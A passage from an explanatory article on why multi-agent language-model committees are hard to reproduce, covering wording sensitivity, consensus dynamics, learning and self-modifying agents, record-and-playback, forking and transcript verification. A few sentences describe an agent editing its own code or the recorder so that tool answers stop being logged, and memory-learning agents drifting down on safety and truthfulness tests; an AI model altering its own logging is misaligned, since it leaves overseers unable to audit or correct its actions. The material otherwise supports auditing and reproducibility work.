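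The contrast between small and large margins also held for words that carry content, for five other policy scenarios and for a smaller model. It was weaker when the agents had neutral names such as "Agent 1". In that case, 5.1 percent of small-margin trials and 0.3 percent of large-margin trials branched.

Of the 15 branches followed to the end, three led to a different decision. Sixteen continuations without a push reproduced every later message and the final state exactly, so the push must have caused the differences.

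The experiment has no single-agent comparison. A model working alone also reads its own earlier words, so a changed word in its notes could change its conclusion. To show that a committee amplifies differences more than one agent does, researchers would have to make the same change to a single agent that writes equally long text, and to several agents that can't read each other's text. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai recommend this comparison for future work. The evidence so far shows that a change can spread through a committee, but it doesn't show that committees are more sensitive to changes than single agents.

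The continuation study also covered only one model with seven billion parameters, one scenario and greedy decoding.

### Is this chaos?

Shimao and colleagues borrow their index from the study of chaos. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points separate exponentially, even though the system stays within fixed bounds. The average rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim_{t→∞} lim_{d₀→0} (1/t) · ln(d(t) / d₀)

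Here d₀ is the initial distance and d(t) is the distance after t steps. The two limits mean that the initial distance is made arbitrarily small and the observation time arbitrarily long.

Twenty rounds of deliberation are far from these limits. The preferences are bounded, so growth in D must soon stop. If D starts at 0.038 and grows at the highest measured rate, it reaches its maximum after about 38 more rounds. That maximum is √2, the largest possible distance between two sets of shares that each add up to one. A chaotic system is also bounded, but its growth can always be observed for longer by starting from a smaller difference, which is impossible with text because the smallest possible difference is one token.

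Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, measured chaos in a language model that takes a weighted average of all possible next tokens as its next input, instead of choosing one token. The model's state can therefore change by arbitrarily small amounts. The feedback loop either settles into repeating text or behaves chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a constant push inside the network. When Jones followed a random sample of the chaotic cases, 74 percent stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps.

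Jones also ran the loops in a number format with about 16 significant digits, changing only how requests were grouped into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. In a chaotic loop, greater precision only delays the divergence. If differences grow tenfold every 20 steps, an error of one part in 100 becomes as large as the state itself after 40 steps, and an error of one part in 10¹⁶ does so after 320.

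Jones points out that ordinary text generation is a different system, partly because its context keeps growing. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai likewise avoid claiming long-run chaos. "Sensitivity to small changes over a limited number of rounds" is clumsier than "chaos" but describes committees more accurately. "Chaos" also suggests that prediction is hopeless, whereas many committees are quite predictable.

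### Groups also converge

Most discussions end in agreement, which should rarely happen if agents amplified every difference. Batra and colleagues ran 12-round debates on 600 questions with three small open models. Of the groups that disagreed at the start, 94 to 99 percent were unanimous by the last round, compared with about 36 percent when the agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers.

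The starting votes also predicted much of the outcome. In three-round debates, 73 to 83 percent of the groups that went from a 2–1 split to unanimity settled on the initial majority's answer. A changed word that doesn't affect the opening votes will therefore usually not change such a group's final answer.

In the simplest model of imitation, each agent copies a randomly chosen member of the group. An option with two of three votes then wins two times in three. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a proof by Choi and colleagues that debate behaves like a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Random copying is also a martingale, so a small initial advantage neither grows nor shrinks on average, although each group eventually ends up on one side. The 73 to 83 percent that Batra and colleagues found suggests a stronger pull towards the majority,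 though the majority may also have won partly because it was more often right. Their benchmark questions had reference answers, unlike the policy questions in the experiments by Shimao and colleagues.

Two-agent debates also settle quickly. In Huang and Caragea (2025), *MADIAVE*, models discussed the attributes of products in an online shop and frequently agreed after one or two rounds. A small fraction of debates never settled because the agents kept changing their answers. By the third round, debate introduced more errors than it corrected.

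Agents can agree on an answer without their texts becoming more alike. On one set of medical questions, Wang and Yang found that the similarity between the reasoning of agreeing agents fell from 0.801 to 0.769 after a round of debate. The share of detected contradictions also fell, from 14.4 to 5.4 percent, but this comparison leaves out questions on which no two agents agreed. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those questions, the share rises instead.

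Some conversations also drift towards a particular style regardless of subject. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), seven models debated 20 controversial topics in pairs. When a model talked to a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a stable end region that depended on the model rather than the topic. In a committee of copies of one model, early differences in tone or structure may well fade.

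### Agreement within a run and agreement between runs

This contradicts the experiments by Shimao and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because convergence brings the agents within one run closer together, whereas D(t) compares separate runs. Five agents can all agree on repair in one run and on replacement in the next.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which this is easy to see. Up to 150 agents have to agree on a name for something. In each step, one agent proposes a word from its list to another, whose model answers yes or no. After a yes, both agents discard all their other words. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it is new. The group reaches consensus when only one word is left across all the lists.

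The researchers varied the temperature from 0.05 to 2. With Mistral 7B, this had no measurable effect on the time to consensus. With Llama 3.1 8B, consensus took about four times as long at the highest temperature as at the lowest. The trend for Phi-3 was uncertain, and some of its runs had not reached consensus when the simulation ended, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that consensus is always reached. A group can therefore be unaffected by random noise in its members' answers, but this depends on the model.

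Their theory for large groups also explains when a lead grows. Suppose only two words remain, and let u be the share of agents that hold only the first word minus the share that hold only the second. Let z be the share that hold both. Then

du/dt = (z/2) · (3π − 2φ − 1) · u

Here π is the probability of a yes when the listener already has the word on its list, and φ the probability when it does not. If 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive, any lead grows, whichever word has it. This expression equals 2 for an ideal listener, with π = 1 and φ = 0, but about −0.1 for Phi-3 at the highest temperature, because the model so often rejected words already on its list. In theory a lead should then shrink, though groups of up to 150 agents still reached consensus, perhaps because the theory is exact only for very large groups.

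The group reaches consensus by amplifying small leads. If the first word is one percentage point ahead in one run and one point behind in another, both groups will agree, but on different words. The two runs move further apart as the members of each group come to agree. A fast and reliable consensus is therefore no evidence that a rerun would reach the same one.

Convergence also weakens the main reason for using a committee, which is that several agents should catch one agent's slip. Batra and colleagues express this as the number of independent voters to which three agents are equivalent:

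n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. If they err independently, ρ is 0 and n_eff is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n_eff is 1. After 12 rounds of debate, n_eff was between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had not seen each other's answers. After a long debate, a mistake that one agent passes on has almost no independent check left.

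### When should a difference die out, and when should it grow?

Pure averaging shrinks differences between runs. In the DeGroot model, a classic description of how opinions spread, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose three agents' support for repair is 60, 50 and 40 percent, and a rewording raises the first to 62. If all three weigh everyone equally, they agree on 50 percent in one run and about 50.7 percent in the other. The largest difference between the runs falls from 2 percentage points to about 0.7.

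A threshold can amplify a small difference even if agents only average their opinions. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each agent averages only with agents whose opinions are close to its own. If two agents start at 40 and 50 percent and the threshold is 10 points, both move to 45. If the second starts at 50.1 instead, the gap exceeds the threshold and neither moves. That 0.1-point difference in one starting opinion shifts both final opinions by about 5 points.

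In both models, no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that opinions do leave that range in deliberations with some model families, so three agents that begin between 40 and 60 percent might end at 80. Simple averaging therefore can't fully explain how such committees behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) finds that interaction can strengthen the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects do not change in proportion to group size. Testing one agent or a smaller committee may therefore be a poor guide to how the deployed committee will behave.

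Reinforcing feedback can erase a small difference between two runs or enlarge it, depending on how evenly the committee is split at the start. Suppose the committee's lead for repair over replacement is measured from −1 (unanimous for replacement) to 1 (unanimous for repair), and discussion multiplies it by 1.3 each round until it reaches either limit. Two runs that start at 0.30 and 0.32 both reach 1 within five rounds, so the difference between them disappears. Two runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 also differ by 0.02, but after 18 rounds one committee is unanimous for repair and the other for replacement.

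A changed word should therefore matter little when the facts or a shared preference clearly favour one option, when most agents already support it, or when the word is filler that no one takes up. It should matter more when the options are nearly tied, when the word enters an argument that other agents repeat, and when they keep it in memory for many rounds. More rounds can help reproducibility by letting a committee with a clear majority settle, or harm it by giving a small lead in an evenly split committee more time to grow.

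An operator can get a first indication of how close a committee is to the other decision by having the agents vote privately before they read each other's messages. If all five choose repair, a changed word would have to switch three votes to change the majority, but if the vote is 3–2, switching one is enough. Rewording can also change the private votes.

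## What do learning and self-modification do to a later replay?

In the examples so far, the bridge committee's agents have started every run in the same state. But many agents now learn from their work, so a committee rerun next month may differ from the one that made the decision. Four parts of an agent can change.

| What changes | Example | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Agent 2 notes that repair estimates tend to be too low. | The old notes, with any scores that the search uses |
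| Prompts and skills | An agent rewrites its standing instructions, or a skill (a written procedure for one type of task). | The old version of every instruction and skill |
| Model weights | A training program adjusts the model after each batch of cases. | The old weights, and the training program's state if training continues during the run |
| The agent's own code | An agent edits the program that calls tools or counts votes. | The old code, and a recorder that the edit can't reach |

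### Why Tuesday's rerun starts from a different memory

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, describe a loop that fits most agents with a memory. At step t, the agent has a memory M_t and receives a case x_t. It searches the memory, answers, and updates the memory. Slightly simplified, the loop is

r_t = Search(M_t, x_t)

y_t = Answer(x_t, r_t)

M_{t+1} = Update(M_t, x_t, y_t, f_t)

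Here r_t is what the search finds, y_t is the answer, and f_t is feedback, such as whether the answer was right. Depending on the system, the update adds an entry, summarises old entries, or replaces some of them when the memory is full.

Suppose Agent 2 has a memory of this kind, which is empty on Monday morning. The committee discusses the bridge, Agent 2 finds a repair cost of 4 million, and the committee votes A, A, B. In the afternoon an engineer points out that the figure leaves out the cost of diverting traffic. Agent 2 stores the case with a note to add 25% for diversions.

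On Tuesday someone submits the same briefing again. The search for similar cases finds Monday's entry because the two briefings are identical. Agent 2 now puts the repair at 5 million and votes for replacement. The votes are A, B, B, although the weights, the briefing, the database and the hardware are the same as on Monday.

Without the engineer's comment, the memory might have made the two runs more alike. Agent 2 would have found its own answer from Monday and could have repeated it. Agreement between the runs would then be poor evidence that the committee is reliable, because the second run would not have been independent of the first.

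### Does self-modification rule out exact replay?

In principle, an agent that rewrites itself can still be replayed. A program that changes its own memory, instructions or code still follows rules, and those rules produce the changes.

If the operator restores Monday's memory, supplies the logged inputs and uses deterministic execution, Agent 2 gives the same first answer as before. The update then starts from the same memory, case, answer and feedback, so it produces the same new memory. Every later step matches for the same reason, however often the agent changes itself.

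The saved starting state deals with the problem in the Tuesday example. Logged inputs and deterministic execution keep the rerun on the same path from there. Feedback is an input too, so the engineer's comment has to arrive at the same point in the rerun. The operator must also leave updates switched on, because if Agent 2 wrote a note in round 1 and used it in round 2, a rerun with locked memory would go differently.

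Replay can still fail if a snapshot is missing or incomplete, if rerunning the update gives a different result, or if the agent has changed the code that makes the recording.

### Incomplete snapshots

An operator usually can't reconstruct an agent's earlier memory from its current one. If the agent only adds entries, the old ones are still there, but summarising or overwriting them destroys information. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Anchor, a memory system that merges similar entries, downgrades stale ones and deletes some entries when the memory is full.

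Saving the text of every entry may not be enough either. In *TAME* (2026), Cheng, Hu and colleagues give each entry a score Q for how useful it has been. Among the entries relevant to a case, the agent retrieves those with the highest scores. After the case, the software adjusts the score of each entry that the agent used:

Q_new = Q + αc(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, c is the entry's estimated contribution (from 0 to 1), and α is the learning rate. Suppose two entries start at 0.5, and one of them contributes fully to a success. With α = 0.2, its score rises to 0.6, and an agent that retrieves one entry per case will now retrieve that one. If a snapshot restores the text but resets both scores to 0.5, the agent may retrieve the other entry.

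Yin and colleagues replayed agents' saved decisions from simulated household tasks with and without one new memory, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Most of the 2,785 memories barely changed the probabilities of the next action, but a small share changed them strongly. The researchers measured the change using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical probabilities and 1 bit for probabilities with no overlap. A memory that turns a 70–30 preference between two actions into 30–70 scores about 0.12 bits.

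A score near zero doesn't guarantee the same action. A shift from 51–49 to 49–51 scores only about 0.0003 bits but reverses the choice under greedy decoding. The household measurements also used only the first token of each action, so they could miss a change from "take the cup" to "take the plate".

An auditor could still use this method to check whether Monday's note explains Tuesday's vote, by replaying Agent 2's turn from the same transcript with and without the note. The method requires the model's token probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide.

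### When a small difference enters the memory

A language model usually writes the memory entries, so rounding and sampling can change them just as they can change a message. These changes then remain in memory after the deliberation ends.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents through the same tasks three times under identical conditions. They tested two memory methods on 12 groups of tasks and compared each with an agent that had no memory. The standard deviation of the success rate was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11. On 109 map tasks, one of the methods widened the gap between the best and worst runs from 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

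These figures are uncertain because a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise and both memory methods share the same baseline runs. Ye and colleagues also read the memories and found a clear example of how a small difference grows. A map website sometimes failed to load in time, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally right, and the agent stored the method. The earlier in a run it did so, the more often it retrieved the method in later tasks. Without a memory, the slow web page would have affected only the task in which it occurred.

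Some systems test an update before accepting it, which can turn a small difference into a large one. *The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller called Janus. When a proposed update departs from the recent direction of change, Janus tests the old and new memories, by default on about 25 tasks, and keeps the one with the better result. Each task accounts for about 4 percentage points of the score, so in a close comparison one changed answer can decide which memory the agent keeps. This resembles a near-tie between two tokens, except that the choice affects all later cases.

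The final memory seems to depend heavily on which updates survive. When Chen and colleagues reduced the stored part of the comparison set from 20 tasks to 15, final accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 81.5 to 74.9 percent, though some of the drop may be due to chance.

Skills raise the same problem. Several of the methods that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* run trial episodes before saving a new version of a skill. Their formula for an update includes the old memory or skill, the agent's latest experience, and a separate term for randomness. A replay has to reproduce that randomness too, or load the saved result of each update.

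### The order of earlier cases

Without a snapshot, an operator might try to rebuild the memory by giving the agent its old cases again. This can work only if the cases arrive in the same order.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of order by running one set of learning tasks in five shuffled orders. After each run they froze the memory and measured its accuracy on the same programming problems. Accuracy varied noticeably between orders with both of the ordinary update methods they tried. Adding Janus raised the accuracy and narrowed the spread. However, they plot only one result per order and sample at a temperature of 0.7 by default, so chance would probably produce some of the spread even if the order stayed the same.

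Ye and colleagues report that an agent without memory solved 54.8 percent of a larger set of 812 web tasks. One memory method raised this rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points in the usual task order and lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks. The usual order happens to begin with easy tasks. The agent without memory solved about 75 percent of tasks near the start and fewer than 40 percent after the 150th.

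Shuffling tasks doesn't always hurt. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes a system that predicts what an agent will observe next. On household tasks, its accuracy was 38.0 percent when similar tasks were grouped together and 42.4 percent when they were mixed with others. For some benchmarks, the best memory setting also depended on task order.

Researchers who compare methods can test several task orders. *AgentStream* (2026) averages its main results over three, and *EASE* (2026) runs the same 120 tasks in six. But replaying a particular decision requires the order that occurred. If two committees share a memory and deliberate at the same time, the order of their updates depends on which finishes first, so the log has to include the updates as well as the cases.

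### Why weight updates are harder to repeat than inference

In a training step, a program runs the model on some text and measures the error. It then runs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The results form the gradient, g. In the simplest method, the new weights are

w_new = w − ηg

where η is the step size. During inference, a rounding difference vanishes from the text as long as the same token still wins. Training has no such choice to absorb it. Unless the difference happens to round away, it becomes part of the weights, and the next step starts from there.

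The backward pass also often uses atomic adds, which inference can usually avoid. It uses them in attention, where the model compares each token's query, a list of numbers, with the keys of earlier tokens. *DASH* (2026) explains that the usual kernel divides the keys and values among the GPU's cores. Each core can finish the gradients for its own keys and values, but the gradient for a query needs contributions from many cores. The kernel combines these contributions with atomic adds, so the order in which they are added can vary.

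A kernel can avoid this by fixing the order, but then some cores may have to wait for others. According to *FoldAttention* (2026), the deterministic modes of two common attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, take 24 and 19 percent longer than the ordinary modes. Thinking Machines Lab describes another version that avoids atomic adds by recomputing some values, which takes 40 percent more arithmetic.

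The slowdown from making training reproducible may be shrinking. With the kernel that *FoldAttention* proposes, a full training step for a model with a billion weights took within 0.5 percent of the time it took with ordinary kernels. Three training runs from scratch also ended with bitwise identical weights after 2,000 steps, or about 32 million tokens. Atomic adds are therefore not a permanent obstacle to exact replay, though these were small training runs by current standards. Exact replay of training on many GPUs also requires combining their gradients in a fixed order.

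An operator can avoid repeating the training by saving the weights after each update. Each save of a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in BF16, which is manageable for an agent that trains once a week but hardly for one that trains after every message.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Usually an inference engine writes the answers and a separate training program computes the gradient. The two use different kernels, so they get slightly different probabilities from the same weights and text. The training program then computes the gradient as if the text had been sampled from its own probabilities, although the text was sampled from the inference engine's.

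Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution to the gradient by

p_trainer / p_sampler

If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.45, the token counts for 0.9 of its usual weight.

Thinking Machines Lab trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. When the lab did not correct for differences between the sampler and the trainer, the reward collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly when the lab corrected for them with importance weighting, and also without the weighting when it made the sampler and trainer agree bit for bit.

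The lab also tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. It stayed at zero with bitwise agreement. Under importance weighting, it stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. In the uncorrected run, it spiked at about the time the reward collapsed.

The test shows that tiny numerical differences can accompany a complete training failure. It included only one run of each kind, so it can't show how often this happens. Importance weighting prevented the collapse just as well as bitwise agreement did. Agreement between sampler and trainer also doesn't make a training run repeatable. If the backward pass uses atomic adds, the two programs can match exactly at every step and still end up with weights that differ from the previous run's.

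The sampler and trainer may also split the model across different numbers of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) modifies both vLLM and a widely used training system to use the tree-based invariant kernels that Zhao and colleagues mention, so that the probabilities still match.

### When an agent edits its own code

Suppose Agent 1 is allowed to edit the program that runs the bridge committee, and in round 2 it changes the parser so that "leaning towards repair" counts as support for repair. A rerun from the old code will make the same edit at the same point, but a rerun from the current code would apply the new parser from round 1 and could go differently. Ordinary version control solves this problem because it keeps every earlier version of the program.

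An edit to the recorder is more serious. If Agent 1 shortens the log to save space and the software stops storing tool answers, the price that Agent 2 read won't be available for a later rerun. Even a perfect snapshot of the starting state won't help, because the price came from outside the system. An agent can also cause this by accident if it rewrites the code for its tool calls and the new version bypasses the recorder.

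The operator can prevent both by running the recorder as a separate program that the agents have no permission to change. All messages, tool answers and updates, including edits to the agents' code, should pass through it.

### Testing a frozen copy

Even if an agent keeps learning, an operator can save copies at regular points and test those. Lin and colleagues do this with agents that learn to trade in simulated markets. Each agent learns from five episodes. The researchers save its memory or skills before the first episode and after each of the five, which gives six checkpoints. They test read-only copies, so testing can't change the agent, and they use episodes that the agent never learns from.

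They also test an agent that doesn't learn, and it did worse on its second test in 23.6 percent of cases. With the method that improved most overall, performance on an earlier type of task fell in 21.3 percent of cases after the agent had learned from three unrelated episodes. Since the agent without learning did worse about as often, that figure isn't by itself evidence of forgetting. Another method produced drops in only 20.8 percent of cases, but they were larger, averaging 5.6 on the benchmark's scale compared with 3.1 for the agent without learning, a problem that the frequency of drops doesn't reveal.

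A test result holds for the copy because its memory, instructions, weights and code stay fixed. The live agent keeps changing, and the changes don't always improve it. When Chen and colleagues tested memories after each fifth of the learning tasks, accuracy with ordinary update methods often rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem with safety. Their agents learned from harmless tasks in mathematics, science, programming and tool use, with feedback only on whether the final answer was correct. As their memory grew, the agents generally got better at the tasks but did worse on tests of qualities such as safety, privacy and truthfulness. The size of the effect varied by subject, and the scores sometimes fluctuated instead of falling steadily. The model's weights never changed, so checking that a committee still uses the same model would not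 reveal this kind of drift.

An auditor who wants to know whether Monday's recommendation was stable should test Monday's copy of the committee, even if nobody uses it any more. An operator deciding whether to trust the committee's next recommendation needs to test the current version, and can switch off learning between the test and the decision so that the committee doesn't change in the meantime.

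## What does playing back a recorded run show?

An operator who can't make the models repeat their answers can still record those answers and replay them. In playback, the committee's own program runs again, but every model and tool answer comes from the recording. Because no model runs, rounding and sampling can't change the answers, but playback also doesn't test the models.

Many papers use "replay" to mean both playing back a recorded run and running the models again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, distinguishes the two and guarantees determinism only when the system uses stored answers instead of new ones from the model.

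### From request to recorded answer

A recorder sits between the committee's program and everything outside it. In the bridge deliberation, the program asks the models for nine messages and three votes, and asks the database for a price. The recorder stores each request in full, along with the answer and its place in the order of events. Playback then takes five steps:

1. The operator restarts the program with the same task, settings and starting state. (A learning agent also needs its old memory.)
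2. The program sends a request, which the recorder intercepts.
3. The recorder compares the request with the stored one at the same position.
4. If they match, the recorder returns the stored answer and the program continues to its next request.
5. If they don't match, playback stops and reports where the two runs parted.

The program therefore gets the original repair cost again, whatever the live database now returns.

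If Agent 1's prompt contains today's date, a strict matching rule fails on the first request, so the operator must either set a simulated clock or configure the recorder to ignore the date. If the recorder ignores too much, it might return the price of a repair for a query about replacement. Agent 2 could also send the same query twice and get two different prices, which the recorder has to return in the original order.

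If an agent makes a request during playback that doesn't match the recording, the safest rule is to stop. Searching the recording for a similar request would let the run continue, but any answer supplied after that point would belong to a different conversation. Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of answers is not enough once an agent asks different questions, and wants experimenters to state a rule for unmatched calls.

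### Why agrepl scores 1.0

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a command-line tool that records an agent's network traffic. During playback, agrepl blocks all outgoing connections and looks up each request by a key. Mudasiru tested it with 250 playbacks across five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0. The median step took 98.3 percent less time.

Both results follow largely from the design. On the tool's public code page, *agrepl*, Taiwrash describes playback as "a lookup, not a re-execution". If the program behaves deterministically between requests, it will send the same requests when it receives the same stored answers. The lookups are fast because no model has to generate anything.

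A lower score would have suggested that the recorder was faulty or had missed some input. A tool that records only network traffic would presumably miss clock readings and locally generated random numbers, because they don't cross the network. The 250 playbacks are a useful test of the recorder and its matching rule, but they provide no evidence about how consistently the models answer.

### Reusing experience is a different task

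*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses the phrase "record and replay" for AgentRR, a system that guides new runs. It records a person or an agent completing a task and summarises the recording into an "experience". An experience can be low-level, listing exact actions such as clicks and calls to other software, or high-level, describing a general procedure that a model can adapt. Check functions test whether each new action stays within limits that held in the recorded run.

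AgentRR might extract the procedure "look up the repair cost, compare it with replacement, then vote" from the bridge deliberation, and a second committee could follow it when discussing a tunnel. In one version of AgentRR, a large model records the task and a small, cheap model carries it out later. Reusing a procedure could well make future runs more alike, but it doesn't reconstruct the old run, so the tunnel committee's votes aren't evidence of what happened in the bridge deliberation.

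### What the recording can and can't establish

Playback shows what each agent wrote, in what order, and what the surrounding program did with it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) states as a theorem that playing back the trace gives the same final result and the same changes to stored data if the program is deterministic and no unrecorded input affects it. The paper calls this internal consistency. It does not show whether the outside world has changed since the run.

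Playing back a recorded run helps an engineer find faults in the program around the agents. If the parser fails only after a certain phrase, playback reproduces that phrase every time, at almost no cost, so the engineer can watch the parser fail and then test a corrected version.

If the corrected parser extracts a different position for Agent 3 in round 1, the table of positions in the next prompt changes. The request then no longer matches the recorded one, and playback stops because the recording has no response to the new prompt.

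Playback also can't show that the models would give the same answers again. An operator who plays back the bridge deliberation 100 times will see the votes A, A, B every time, but this is no more evidence of stability than rereading the minutes of a meeting. Playback also doesn't explain why an agent voted as it did. Testing whether Agent 2 changed its answer because of the word "only" requires removing the word and running the model again.

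Playing back a recorded run shows what happened only if the log is genuine and complete. *NovaFabric* reconstructs runs from a sealed record designed to reveal tampering. Such a seal protects against later edits, but it can't reveal a false entry made before the record was sealed.

### Playing back to one step, then going live

Forking combines playback with re-execution. The operator plays back the recording up to a chosen step, then reconnects the live models and tools. If an engineer suspects that Agent 3's message in round 2 misled the bridge committee, the program can play back the first five messages, give Agent 3 an extra instruction, and run the remaining four messages and the votes live. Agent 3 then reads the same input as in the original run, plus the instruction.

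*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a system for recording and playing back multi-agent runs. It records every model and tool answer, along with the order of events and the dependencies between them. During playback, it checks each request's position and content against the recording and stops at the first mismatch. At a chosen step, it can add advice to the agent's prompt before switching from recorded answers to live ones.

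A recorded answer restores what the agents saw, but not necessarily the effects of their actions. If Agent 2 had booked a site inspection, playback would return "booking confirmed" without making a booking. A live agent that later tried to change the inspection date would find no booking to change. The operator must restore the outside system as well, or choose a fork that doesn't depend on it.

Comparing the text output of two replays won't reliably reveal differences in their underlying state. In four of the failed AppWorld runs that Liu and Lu replayed, two ways of handling random numbers gave the same printed output and the same verdict but left different rows in the simulated phone's database. In another case, the database rows also matched until Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request from both end states. The responses were identical, but the stored rows now differed because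 the two random-number generators had reached different positions. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same seed before the request, the difference disappeared.

### How often does a failure recur after a fork?

Luan and colleagues ran three multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, on 200 web tasks each. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Human annotators read each failed run and marked the earliest agent error that led to the failure. The researchers then played back each failed run up to the step before that error and let the rest run live. They did this three times per failure and compared the results with three reruns of the whole task. All requests used the same hosted model at temperature zero.

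The recorded part was exact in all 1,608 attempts, which is again what the design should produce. The live part was less predictable.

| | Fork just before the error | Full rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, share of all attempts | 80.78% | 67.97% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 52.43% | 41.42% |

Even with an identical history, about one attempt in five did not reproduce the original failure. In one case, three forks from the same history gave three different unsupported answers with no tool calls in between, so the variation must have come from the model service. In another, the original run got a normal response from Wikipedia, but the fork got an error because the site was limiting requests.

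Forking probably has a larger advantage in long deliberations. In 71 percent of cases, the error came so early that the system could play back only two or three steps, and forking beat a full rerun by 9.8 percentage points. With at least nine recorded steps, the difference was 25.7 points.

A language model judged whether two failures were the same, which adds some uncertainty. When the researchers checked 72 of its judgments, they agreed with 64, disagreed with five and could not decide on three. In all five disagreements, the model had missed a recurrence, so the true recurrence rates may be slightly higher.

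### Was it the fix or a fresh draw?

Suppose the bridge committee fails in 70 percent of live continuations from a certain step, and an engineer adds an instruction that has no effect on that rate. If the engineer allows three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, so the instruction will probably seem to have worked.

Luan and colleagues compared common repair methods. Rerunning the task up to three times, with no advice, produced an accepted answer in 6.9 percent of the failed cases. The rate was 4.3 percent when the system was first asked to reflect on its failed answer, and 3.7 percent when a separate critic gave advice. The differences are too small to show that advice does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

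Successful runs also often failed when repeated. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Some of these failures are to be expected, because any group of runs chosen for having succeeded will include some that succeeded by luck. A single success after a repair could also be luck, so it isn't enough to show that the repair worked.

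A benchmark can accept an answer that didn't come from solving the task. One question asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and none of the runs found the weather data. Two of the repair methods ended with a statement that the rate couldn't be determined. The plain rerun gave 30 percent, with a note that the answer relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted it.

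A more targeted method did better. It forked the run at a suspicious step, such as an action that contradicted the agent's plan, and added advice specific to the problem. This repaired 20.2 percent of the failures in one attempt each. Forking at a random step without such evidence repaired 3.7 percent, so playback alone doesn't account for the gain. However, the method changes both where the run forks and the advice, and Luan and colleagues note that they can't say how much each contributes.

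To tell whether the instruction fixed the problem or the new run succeeded by chance, the engineer should fork at the same step many times with the instruction and many times without it, and compare the success rates. Both groups then share the same history and the same chance of succeeding by luck.

### Running the model again within a tolerance

Playback and forking use the recorded answers without checking that the named model wrote them. An auditor may want to check this, which requires running the model again. Different hardware rarely gives identical logits, so approximate replay accepts small differences and rejects large ones.

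A verifier can check the transcript without regenerating it. The verifier feeds the recorded prompt and answer through the model in one pass and tests whether each recorded token is consistent with the model's predictions. The model predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so a different prediction at one position doesn't change the text used to check later ones. Processing recorded text this way is also much faster than generating it token by token.

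Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test that works for sampled text if the verifier knows the seed. It relies on a sampling method that adds random noise to every logit and takes the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and g_i is noise computed from the seed. With the right kind of noise, known as Gumbel noise, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. If t is the recorded token, its divergence is

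δ = max_i z_i − z_t

Suppose "repair", "replace" and "close" have logits of 18, 17 and 16, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of −0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The totals are 17.8, 17.7 and 16.1. δ is the highest total minus the total for the word in the transcript, so it is 0 if the transcript contains "repair", 0.1 if it contains "replace" and 1.7 if it contains "close". Rounding could easily explain a δ of 0.1 but is unlikely to explain one of 1.7.

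One token proves little, so the verifier caps each δ at a maximum and averages over n tokens:

S = (1/n) · Σ_j min(δ_j, Δ_max)

The verifier raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, it measures S on runs known to be correct, preferably on several types of GPU. In comparisons of correct runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest of the three that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The figures measure how well S separates honest batches from altered ones at thresholds that raise a false alarm for at most 1 percent of honest batches. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

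| Change by the provider | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
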